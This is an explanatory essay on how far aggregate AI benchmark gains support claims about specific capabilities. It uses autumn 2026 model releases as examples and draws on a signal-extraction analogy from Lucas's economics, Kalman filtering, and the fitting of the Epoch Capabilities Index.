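# Reading aggregate benchmark gains as evidence of specific AI capabilities

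## Aggregate scores and the claims drawn from them

Developers and outside evaluators measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They may test a new model on dozens of them. To make the results easier to read, people combine them into a single number, called an aggregate score. They then infer from this score that the model has become better at science, coding, or breaking into computer systems, but the score often doesn't fully support that claim.

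OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 is a typical case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the model and a cheaper one, GPT-6.2 Sol, under the heading "A new standard for professional work". The company reported gains over the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, and 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test built on projects in consulting, finance and design. It also gained 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of research tasks that a model works through at a command line. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported the science scores alongside OpenAI's statement that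 it believed Astra to be the best model in the world for scientists. In the trade press, Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, summed up the release as "stronger coding, cyber and efficiency gains".

Outside tests found that Astra's coding results did not match its strong overall scores. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests on new models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that Astra scored 5 points above its predecessor on a general index but the same on the firm's separate Coding Agent Index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar split on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven domains, where Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. OpenAI's coding claim may still be right on its own terms, since it rests partly on cleaner code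 style, which a pass rate can miss. But anyone who knew only about the 5-point rise would probably have guessed that the coding score had risen too.

### Benchmarks, capabilities and the main kinds of aggregate

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. A capability is what the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) complains that AI researchers mostly report the two as if they were the same. In Kearns's view, users and policymakers mainly care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics test, because the general ability determines whether it can file taxes or teach children.

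The simplest aggregate is the mean of the benchmark scores. It gives every benchmark equal weight, but a benchmark on which models differ by forty points affects the gap between their means far more than one on which they differ by four.

The compiler of a weighted index chooses how much each benchmark counts. For version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and between 5% and 15% to each benchmark within them. A 5-point rise on such an index can come from a 5-point gain on every benchmark, or from a 33-point gain on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark with a 15% weight, and no change on the others. The compiler's choices also affect the scores of models that have not changed. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 in early September 2026 to 57 on the late October version, after the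 firm swapped tests and changed the weights.

A fitted index uses a statistical model to weight the benchmarks, estimating each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the results together. The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain.

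Preference ratings, such as those on the website Arena, need no answer key. People compare anonymous answers and vote, and the site turns the votes into a chess-style rating. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in eighth place on Arena in the last full week of November 2026, with 1502 ± 8 points, and notes that the ranking reflects users' preferences and does not test ability in absolute terms. The same model had led the Artificial Analysis index earlier that month.

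A time horizon expresses results on many tasks as a length of time. The evaluators record how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimate the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. A 50% time horizon of four hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The research organisation METR publishes the series that most people quote.

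### What a score gain is made of

Whatever the aggregate, its raw material is gains on single benchmarks, and it helps to split each of these into three parts. For a benchmark *k*:

observed gain on *k* = general component + specific component + measurement error

or, in symbols, Δₖ = gₖ + sₖ + eₖ.

The general component is the part of the gain shared across most benchmarks. It carries the subscript *k* because the same overall improvement may raise the score by ten points on a hard test and by one point on a nearly saturated one. The specific component is the part of a real capability gain confined to one domain, beyond the general component. It can be negative, when a model improves at most things but lags at one. Measurement error is the part of the gain that reflects no change in capability. Some of it is random, such as luck in which tasks the test contains, and some is systematic, as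 when the model has seen the answers in training.

Suppose a model gains 8 points on a cybersecurity test. All 8 could come from general improvement. The gain could also combine 3 points of general improvement, 4 points of improvement specific to cybersecurity and 1 point of error, or 7 points of general improvement and 3 points of error with a loss of 2 points in cybersecurity-specific skill. The score gives only the sum of the three components, so it is not enough to determine each one.

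If each benchmark has a weight wₖ, the gain on a weighted index is the sum of wₖ(gₖ + sₖ + eₖ). The general components gₖ mostly have the same sign, so they accumulate. The random errors eₖ partly cancel, and so do the specific components sₖ when a model improves in one domain and gets worse in another. A specific component that isn't offset still counts only in proportion to its weight. If coding makes up a quarter of the index, a 4-point gain specific to coding raises the total by one point. An aggregate therefore measures the general component fairly well but any specific component poorly.

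The error term can be large when a benchmark has few tasks. Artificial Analysis counts 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. If OpenAI ran the same 70, its 9-point gain comes to about six tasks. If we treat the tasks as a sample of all the research tasks that the test's makers might have picked, and if a model passes half of them, its score has a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 70), or about 6 points. The difference between two such scores, if they are independent, has a standard error of about 8.5 points. The real uncertainty is smaller because both models face the same tasks and evaluators can average over repeated runs, but it is still large enough to matter for a claim about the best model for scientists.

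### Two questions and two mistakes

A model has become better at *k* if gₖ + sₖ is above zero, but there has been progress specific to *k* only if sₖ is above zero. People often confuse these two claims because a phrase like "a big advance in cyber capability" can mean either. A general rise may be enough to show that a model has become better at cybersecurity without showing whether there was any progress specific to cybersecurity.

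Whether the source of a gain matters depends on the decision. A company choosing a coding assistant needs to know how well the model codes, not where the ability came from. The same is true of a safety team asking whether a model has become dangerous. Someone asking whether a new training method worked, or whether attack skills are improving faster than other skills, needs to know how much of the gain is specific to the ability in question.

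A gain on tests of one skill may reflect general improvement rather than progress specific to that skill. Astra gained 5.2 and 6.2 points on tests of professional work and 5 points on a general index. The comparison is rough because points on different tests are not a common unit, but these figures don't show that professional work improved more than other skills. OpenAI's heading is still defensible as a claim that the model does professional work better than before. Better evidence of a larger gain in professional work would come from outside the scores, for instance from OpenAI's statement, relayed by IBTimes UK, that it trained the model to follow the templates that professionals supply.

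The opposite mistake is to take a narrow gain for a general one. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said the model likely marked the onset of artificial general intelligence, and its president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Much of the launch concerned a single skill, operating ordinary software by mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had the two models tied on its general index. The tie shows that a 7-point gain in computer use can occur without any change in a broad average. It does not disprove a general rise, because the index contains a limited set of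 tests and OpenAI's case also covered mathematics and science.

The releases of that autumn make the point in both directions:

| New model, compared with | General index | Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | 0 | +2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, with GPT-6 Astra (November) | +5 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, with GPT-6.1 Sol (November) | +2 | −3 |

Artificial Analysis traces Sol's fall in the last row to one component, a test of questions about code. Sol lost 14 points on it because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor did. That is a real fault, but it doesn't by itself show that Sol is worse at programming.

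### Construct validity

The decomposition assumes that benchmark *k* measures capability *k*, which may be false. Psychologists cannot observe a trait like extraversion directly, so they ask whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, which they call construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models by separating the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number. They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable with reading it as a measure of logical reasoning, and they think leaked questions probably account for some of the rise in scores.

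"Measuring What Matters" mainly contributes a survey of papers that introduce benchmarks. The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and filtered them by keyword and then with a language model. Twenty-nine experts read the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark and met the survey's criteria. Only 53.4% of the 445 offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Where papers defined the phenomenon they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested.

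These figures have limits. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). More importantly, the review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as GDPval v2 and several of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index. The review therefore doesn't show whether those benchmarks are better or worse than the academic ones.

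Even a carefully designed benchmark can have a misleading name. BBQ is a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not give enough information. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore report less bias when the model has only become better at reasoning.

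### Who relies on the inference

Developers draw these inferences first and most publicly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google and Anthropic both cite the Artificial Analysis index. Developers also use scores, less publicly, to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold that calls for stronger safeguards.

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute usually need to answer a narrow question, like whether a model can carry out a network attack. A general index provides only indirect evidence about this. An institute may raise a false alarm if it treats a rise in the index as a leap in attack skills, or miss a gain confined to cybersecurity because the index is flat.

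Forecasters extrapolate aggregate scores and convert them into other quantities. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. A forecaster who uses that rule to predict a model's time horizon on software tasks assumes that the software-specific component of its performance stays near zero.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported the lead in its headline and added further down that the model was weaker than Opus 5.5 at programming and trailed three other rivals at knowledge work. A firm that relied on the headline to choose a model for programming would have picked the wrong one.

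## How far a noisy aggregate should move a belief

In the 1970s, economists worked on how to split a gain into its components, with prices instead of scores. Their method, signal extraction, estimates an unseen quantity from an observation that mixes it with others, based on how much each usually varies.

### A producer who sees one price

Suppose a baker finds that she can sell bread for 8% more than she expected. If customers want more bread, she should bake more. If all prices have risen by 8%, including those of flour and everything she buys with her earnings, she gains nothing and has no reason to bake more. She sees the price of bread today but will learn only later what happened to other prices.

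*Expectations and the Neutrality of Money* (Lucas, 1972) models this problem in a small economy. Young people produce goods and sell them to old people for money, in two markets with no communication between them. Each market gets half of the buyers' money, but the producers are divided between the markets at random. The government also hands out a random amount of new money. A producer who gets a high price therefore cannot tell whether there is more money in both markets or there are fewer producers in their own market.

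If only the money supply varied, producers could infer the change from the price, and output would not change. If only the division of producers between markets varied, those with few competitors would work more. When both vary, producers respond to the price in a way that falls between these two cases. New money then raises output, because they mistake part of its effect for demand for their own goods.

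The following year Lucas, in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs*, worked out the size of the compromise in a simpler model with many markets. Producers know from experience what general price level to expect. The surprise in a producer's own price, *x*, measured in percent, has two parts:

x = g + s

Here *g* is the unexpected rise in the general price level and *s* is the part specific to the producer's own market. The two are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances G and S.

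The producer attributes a share *w* of the surprise to her own market, so her estimate of *s* is *wx*. Her error is s − w(g + s), which equals (1 − w)s − wg. Because *g* and *s* are independent, her average squared error is

(1 − w)²S + w²G

The first term is the cost of missing real demand for her good, and the second is the cost of reacting to general inflation. A larger *w* shrinks the first and increases the second. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which gives (1 − w)S = wG, and so

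w = S / (S + G)

The weight on the specific part is its variance divided by the total variance. If the distributions are normal, no other rule has a smaller average squared error.

If the price of bread usually differs from the general price level by 3%, and the general level usually differs from its expected path by 1%, the variances are 9 and 1. The baker should then attribute nine-tenths of the 8% surprise, or 7.2 points, to demand for bread. In a country where the general level usually differs from its expected path by 9%, the variances are 9 and 81, and she should attribute only 0.8 points to demand for bread.

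### The test in eighteen countries

The formula predicts that people respond less to local prices where the general price level is more volatile. This matters for whole economies because an unexpected increase in total spending raises every price at once. Producers used to stable prices will mistake much of the rise for higher local demand and produce more, while those used to inflation will mostly charge more.

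Lucas tested this on annual data from eighteen countries for 1951–67. In the United States, an extra percentage point of growth in total spending raised output by an estimated 0.91% relative to trend in the same year. In Argentina, where the variance of spending growth was 24 times as large, the estimate was 0.01%. It was 0.02% in Paraguay, the other country with very volatile prices, and at least 0.29% in the remaining countries.

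The evidence is weaker than the contrast between volatile and stable countries suggests. Lucas remarked that the sample provided only two "points", one for each group. Among the sixteen stable countries, the correlation between the volatility of spending and the response of output, calculated from his tables, is only about −0.2. Canada had the most volatile spending of the sixteen and the third-largest response.

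*The New Keynesian Economics and the Output-Inflation Trade-off* (Ball, Mankiw and Romer, 1988) offers another explanation for the pattern. It assumes that firms rarely change their prices because doing so is costly, so extra spending raises output until they do. Where spending is volatile, firms revise their prices more often, and extra spending has less effect on output. This explanation doesn't require anyone to confuse one kind of price rise with another. To tell the theories apart, Ball and colleagues looked at average inflation. Higher average inflation also makes firms revise prices more often, but in Lucas's model it doesn't affect how output responds to spending. They report that the evidence favours their account.

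That dispute is about how producers behave. It doesn't affect the formula for *w*, which gives the best estimate for anyone who sees a sum of independent, normal parts and knows their variances. We can still use the formula as a standard for judging inferences, even if few bakers meet it.

### A surprise gain on a cyber benchmark

A benchmark gain has a third part, measurement error, so the surprise is x = g + s + e. The error's variance, E, joins the others in the denominator:

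w = S / (G + S + E)

Suppose an evaluator expected a new model to gain 5 points on a cyber benchmark, based on the trend, and it gained 13, a surprise of 8 points. Suppose also that the three components, likewise measured as departures from the trend, have variances of 9 (general), 4 (specific) and 3 (error). These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The weight on the specific component is 4/16, so the 8-point surprise implies 2.0 points of progress specific to cyber. The general component accounts for another 4.5 points and error for 1.5. The best estimate is therefore that the model improved at cyber by 6.5 points more than expected, and less than a third of that is specific to cyber.

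The score leaves a lot of doubt about the specific component. It reduces the standard deviation of the evaluator's uncertainty only from 2 points to 1.7. It raises the probability that specific progress beat its trend from 50% to about 88%.

Knowing the general gain helps more. If the evaluator knows it was 6 points above trend, only 2 points are left to divide between specific progress and error. The weight is now 4/(4 + 3), and the estimate falls to 1.1. If the general gain was only 1 point above trend, 7 points are left, and the estimate from the same cyber score rises to 4.0.

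The counterpart to Lucas's prediction is that a single cyber score is least informative about cyber-specific progress when general progress is most erratic. If the variance of general progress rises from 9 to 36, the estimate of cyber-specific progress falls from 2.0 to 0.7.

### From an average back to one domain

Now suppose the evaluator sees only the equal-weight average of ten such benchmarks, each from a different domain, and it rises 2 points more than expected. The general component is the same on all ten, so averaging leaves its variance at 9. The specific components and errors are independent, so averaging cuts their variances to a tenth, and the variance of the average is 9 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 9.7.

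To estimate any quantity from the average, the evaluator divides that quantity's covariance with the average (a measure of how far the two move together) by 9.7 and multiplies by the surprise. The total improvement in one domain, general and specific together, has a covariance of 9 + 0.4 = 9.4, so the estimate is 2 × 9.4/9.7, or about 1.9 points. The specific component alone has a covariance of only 0.4, because it enters the average with a weight of one-tenth, so its estimate is 2 × 0.4/9.7, or 0.08 points.

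| What the evaluator sees | General component | Total improvement in the domain | Specific component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise of 8 on one cyber benchmark | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| The same, with the general gain known to be 6 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, with the general gain known to be 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Surprise of 2 on the average of ten benchmarks | 1.86 | 1.94 | 0.08 |

The average is good evidence that the model is better at cyber than expected, though there is still about one chance in six that it is not. It is almost no evidence of progress specific to cyber, and adding more benchmarks weakens that evidence further. With a hundred domains instead of ten, the average measures the general component more precisely, but a surprise of 2 implies less than 0.01 points of specific progress in any one domain.

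### More tests and more releases

An evaluator who doubts a single cyber score might run more cyber tests on the same model. If the tests share the general and specific components and have independent errors, averaging them reduces the error but not the general component, so the weight cannot exceed 4/(9 + 4). An average surprise of 8 therefore implies at most 2.5 points of specific progress, however many cyber tests are run. To estimate specific progress more precisely, the evaluator has to test something other than cyber.

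Scores also arrive one release at a time. The method for combining them grew out of work on income. In the 1950s Milton Friedman suggested that people forecast their income by averaging past incomes, with weights that shrink by a constant proportion for each step back in time. In 1960 John Muth worked out how income would have to behave for this to be the best forecast. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, income has to be the sum of a lasting level that drifts at random and a disturbance that disappears after one period.

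The best forecaster then follows a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

This is a case of the Kalman filter, a procedure for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy observations. The fraction *K*, called the Kalman gain, is the variance of the forecaster's belief about the hidden level divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. It is the same ratio as before, except that the variance of the belief now depends on everything the forecaster has already seen.

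In QuantEcon's example, the hidden level drifts with a standard deviation of 1 per period and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the estimate's error settles at about 5.5 before each observation. Each observation cuts it to 4.5, and the next period's drift adds 1 back. *K* is therefore 5.5/(5.5 + 25), or 0.18.

Suppose a developer's cyber scores behave like this once the evaluator has subtracted the trend and the general component. A single high score may well be luck, so a release that scores 10 points above the current estimate should raise it by only 1.8 points. If the next four releases score just as high, luck becomes a less likely explanation, and the estimate will have risen by 6.3 points in all.

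Evaluators can use persistence to distinguish a lasting change from a passing error, but not a specific change from a general one, because both can last. If all capabilities start to improve faster, an evaluator who follows only cyber scores will see a persistent rise and may attribute it to a change specific to cyber. A Kalman filter can track general and specific levels at the same time, but it needs scores from other domains to do so.

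### Wrong variances and shared errors

This calculation requires the right ratios between the three variances, but not their exact sizes, since doubling all three leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose the evaluator believes the general variance is 1 when it is really 9. The weight on the specific component becomes 4/8, so the evaluator attributes 4 points of the 8-point surprise to specific progress, twice as much as the evidence supports.

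Over many releases, the correct weight of 0.25 gives an average squared error of 3. A weight of 0.5 gives 4, the same as ignoring the cyber benchmark and always assuming that specific progress was on trend. Treating the whole surprise as specific, which is a weight of 1, gives 12. A weight that is too small never gives a larger average error than ignoring the benchmark, so an evaluator who is unsure of the variances should lean towards the smaller weight.

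Errors may also be correlated, perhaps because answers to several tests leaked into the training data. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, they contribute 1.65 to the variance of the ten-benchmark average, compared with 0.3 when they are independent. The surprise of 2 then implies only slightly less improvement in a given domain, 1.7 points instead of 1.9, but the uncertainty about the general component grows from a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.3. Adding benchmarks hardly helps, because with that correlation the errors contribute at least 1.5 to the variance however many benchmarks there are.

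Shared errors do more harm when all the tests come from one domain. Suppose the evaluator knows the general gain, and gains on ten cyber benchmarks average 5 points more than it would explain. The best estimate of cyber-specific progress is 4.7 points if the benchmarks' errors are independent, but 2.9 if they all have the same error, because ten tests with the same error provide no more information than one. An error that affects every domain equally is less of a problem for estimating specific progress because, like the general gain, it cancels out when the evaluator compares cyber with the other domains. It will still inflate any estimate of the model's overall improvement.

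### Published prices and published scores

The main objection to Lucas's model is that producers soon learn the aggregate figures. *Imperfect Common Knowledge and the Effects of Monetary Policy* (Woodford, 2001) explains that this objection led many economists to lose interest in this kind of explanation in the early 1980s. In the model, new money stops affecting output as soon as the aggregate figures become public. Statistical agencies publish price indices quickly, and central banks publish the money supply within weeks. Yet when a central bank unexpectedly cuts interest rates, output peaks about six quarters later and is still noticeably higher after ten.

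The reply is that people don't use all the information they could look up. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treats a person as a communication channel that can carry only so much information per period, measured in bits. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2009), in *Optimal Sticky Prices Under Rational Inattention*, give the formula for the simplest case, a normally distributed quantity that takes a fresh, independent value each period. If the correlation between the quantity and the person's impression of it is *ρ*, the information flow is

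½ log₂(1 / (1 − ρ²))

Someone who can devote one bit of attention per period to a price index can remove three-quarters of its variance, and half a bit removes half. The remaining variance acts as noise, so the person faces a signal-extraction problem even when the exact figure is easy to look up. *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention* (Luo and Young, 2014) shows that the signal-extraction and rational-inattention theories agree for a single quantity if the signal-to-noise ratio and the person's capacity are both fixed, but can differ when there are several quantities to follow.

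Woodford uses this idea to explain why the effects of monetary policy last. Each firm perceives total spending with its own error. Its best price depends on what other firms charge, so it has to guess what they have noticed and what they think others have noticed. These guesses adjust more slowly than the firm's own view of the economy, so prices still lag after most firms have a fairly good idea of what has happened.

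In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, firms choose what to watch. When American prices change, they change by about 10% on average. Matching this in the model requires making conditions in a firm's own market about ten times as volatile as those in the whole economy. Firms in the model therefore give nearly all their attention to their own market and respond slowly to changes in the wider economy. This result depends on how much attention firms have, and Maćkowiak and Wiederholt concede that they have no independent evidence on this. They chose a value that keeps firms close to their most profitable prices. The model shows only that inattention could cost each firm little profit and still matter for the economy.

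The objection is stronger for benchmarks than for prices, because component scores often come out on the same day as the aggregate. Artificial Analysis's separate coding index, for instance, let readers check whether GPT-6.2 Astra's overall gain extended to coding. In the worked example, seeing the other nine benchmarks would reduce the uncertainty about the general gain from a standard deviation of 3 points to about 0.85. The evaluator would then put a weight of 0.52 on the part of the cyber surprise that the other nine don't explain, close to the 0.57 they would use if they knew the general gain exactly.

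But an evaluator can learn less from published scores than the baker could from a published price index. Once the baker knows the general price level, she can subtract it to find exactly how the price of bread moved relative to other prices. When an evaluator subtracts the general gain from a cyber score, the remainder still mixes specific progress with measurement error, so even a careful comparison of subscores needs a statistical test.

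Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023) observe in *Rational Inattention* that people can digest little of the information now available, so what they know depends largely on what they choose to look at. This also applies to benchmark results. An investor may read only a model's rank on an index. A team responsible for cyber risk will read the cyber scores closely but may not check whether the other scores rose too, much as firms in the paper's economic model neglect the wider economy.

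This kind of inattention explains vague beliefs better than exaggerated ones. A rational reader who saw only the 2-point surprise on the average would infer 0.08 points of progress specific to cyber. A reader who infers the full 2 points is making a mistake that limited attention alone does not explain, and only experiments on how people update their beliefs can show how common that mistake is.

### Where the analogy fails

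Lucas assumes that the producers in his model know the variances, but an evaluator has to estimate them from a short record. Suppose an evaluator estimates the specific variance at 4 from ten past releases. Even if the evaluator could observe the specific component directly, a 95% interval for its variance would run from about 1.9 to 13. With the other two variances at 9 and 3, the surprise of 8 on the cyber benchmark could then imply anything from 1.1 to 4.2 points of specific progress. The uncertainty is larger in practice, because nobody observes the specific component directly, successive models from one developer share data and methods, and a new training technique can make the old variances useless.

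Developers can also train a model towards a benchmark and choose which scores to publish. When they do, the error no longer averages zero. If training towards the test added 4 of the 8 surprise points, only the other 4 should go into the formula, and the estimate of specific progress drops from 2.0 to 1.0. A reader who doesn't know about the training can't make this correction.

The government is the one participant in Lucas's economy that might exploit other people's confusion, since it can raise output for a while through unexpected inflation. Lucas concluded that this trade-off tends to "fade away the more frequently it is used, or abused", because producers learn to expect volatile prices and stop responding. Readers of benchmark results can similarly protect themselves by discounting reported gains. If inflated scores became common enough to raise the error variance from 3 to 19, the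 weight on specific progress would fall from a quarter to an eighth, and developers with real gains would get half as much credit for them.

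## How capability indices turn many benchmarks into one number

The worked example with ten benchmarks assumed that general progress raises every score by the same number of points. Real benchmarks differ in difficulty, and most models are tested on only some of them. A fitted index such as the ECI accounts for both.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI. The paper was a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded it. The method adapts item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, but these are often unavailable, so the ECI uses a model's overall score on each benchmark.

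### One curve for each benchmark

The formula has three unknowns:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

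Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steep slope, so a model needs about 13 more points on the index to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a shallow slope, so the same increase takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but over a narrower range.

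A model with a single value of *C* can get very different scores on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index value of about 142 scored 78% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A harder test should give a lower score, so the gap doesn't mean that the model's abilities are uneven.

*C* captures the general component of the decomposition, and the formula has no term for a specific one. If a model codes better than its *C* implies, the difference between its actual and predicted scores, called the residual, counts as error. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would work, and other researchers have since built indices with several dimensions.

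### Fitting the curves and fixing the scale

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They could still compare the models because the benchmarks overlapped. If one model was scored on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B link all three. To ensure enough overlap, the researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

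They fitted the curves by least squares. The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the index's steady rise over time was not built into the method.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves α × (C − D) unchanged. The researchers therefore set the scale arbitrarily by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. The ratio of those two numbers isn't meaningful, because choosing a different zero would change it.

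The public index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Epoch AI has replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, and it reports the mean with a 90% interval. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

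These intervals can be wide for strong models. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about 7 points, more than the 5 that once corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI also warns that new results for other models may shift a model's score slightly, because the fit uses all the data at once. Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses mostly internal benchmarks, so its values aren't comparable with the public ones.

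### Equal gains in capability, unequal gains in score

According to Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Suppose a model starts at 2.0 and its successors improve at that rate for two years. On three benchmarks with a slope of 2, the formula gives these scores:

| Benchmark difficulty | Capability 2.0 | Capability 2.55 | Capability 3.10 |
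|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (easy) | 95.3% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| 2.0 (medium) | 50.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| 4.0 (hard) | 1.8% | 5.2% | 14.2% |
| Mean of the three | 49.0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

In the first year, the same improvement adds 25 points to the medium benchmark and about 3 to each of the others. Someone comparing raw gains might conclude that the model made a breakthrough in whatever the medium benchmark tests. The mean rises by 10.5 points in the first year and 8.4 in the second, which looks like a slowdown even though capability grew by the same amount in both.

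The curves also determine how much each benchmark influences the index. If the slopes and difficulties stay fixed, a least-squares fit raises the capability estimate of the model at 2.0 about 14 times as much for scoring one point above prediction on the medium test alone as for doing so on the hard test alone. Early progress confined to a hard domain may therefore barely raise the index. The current Bayesian version assumes less noise in scores near 0% and 100%, which gives those scores more influence.

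All of this depends on the shape of the curve. On the S-shaped curve, going from 88% to 98% takes nearly five times as large a gain in capability as going from 45% to 55%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the two steps equal. It fitted about as well, explaining 87% of the variation in scores against 86% for the S-curve, so we can't tell from the data which steps in capability are equal.

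*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection. Epoch AI holds that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay argues that equal intervals come from assuming that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data support only a ranking of the models. The essay acknowledges that swapping one standard curve for another would change little in the broad picture. I think its narrower conclusion is right that the index gives better evidence of which of two models is more capable than of how large the difference is.

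### When the set of benchmarks changes

The index depends on the mix of benchmarks as well as the curves. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect count it twice, without any new data. Conversely, MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, contributes only one score per model to the fit, the same as a test with a few dozen tasks.

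To check how much the mix of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the index 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The overall trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But random removal leaves the balance between subjects much the same, so it can't show whether the whole collection favors some subjects over others. If benchmark makers add many hard coding tests, a model that is especially good at coding will rise on the index, and part of its "general" gain will be a coding gain. An imbalance like this could also affect the researchers' attempts to find changes in the rate of progress, which use the same index.

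The estimates are weakest at the frontier, where only the hardest benchmarks still separate the models. Suppose every model so far scores about 2% on a new test. The models are about 1.9 units short of the test's difficulty if its slope is 2, but 3.9 units short if its slope is 1. Scores near the bottom of the curve can't distinguish the two cases. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Easy tests don't help much either. In the table above, the second year of progress adds only about one point to the easy benchmark, a gain that a few errors in the answer key could hide.

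### Weighted averages and their versions

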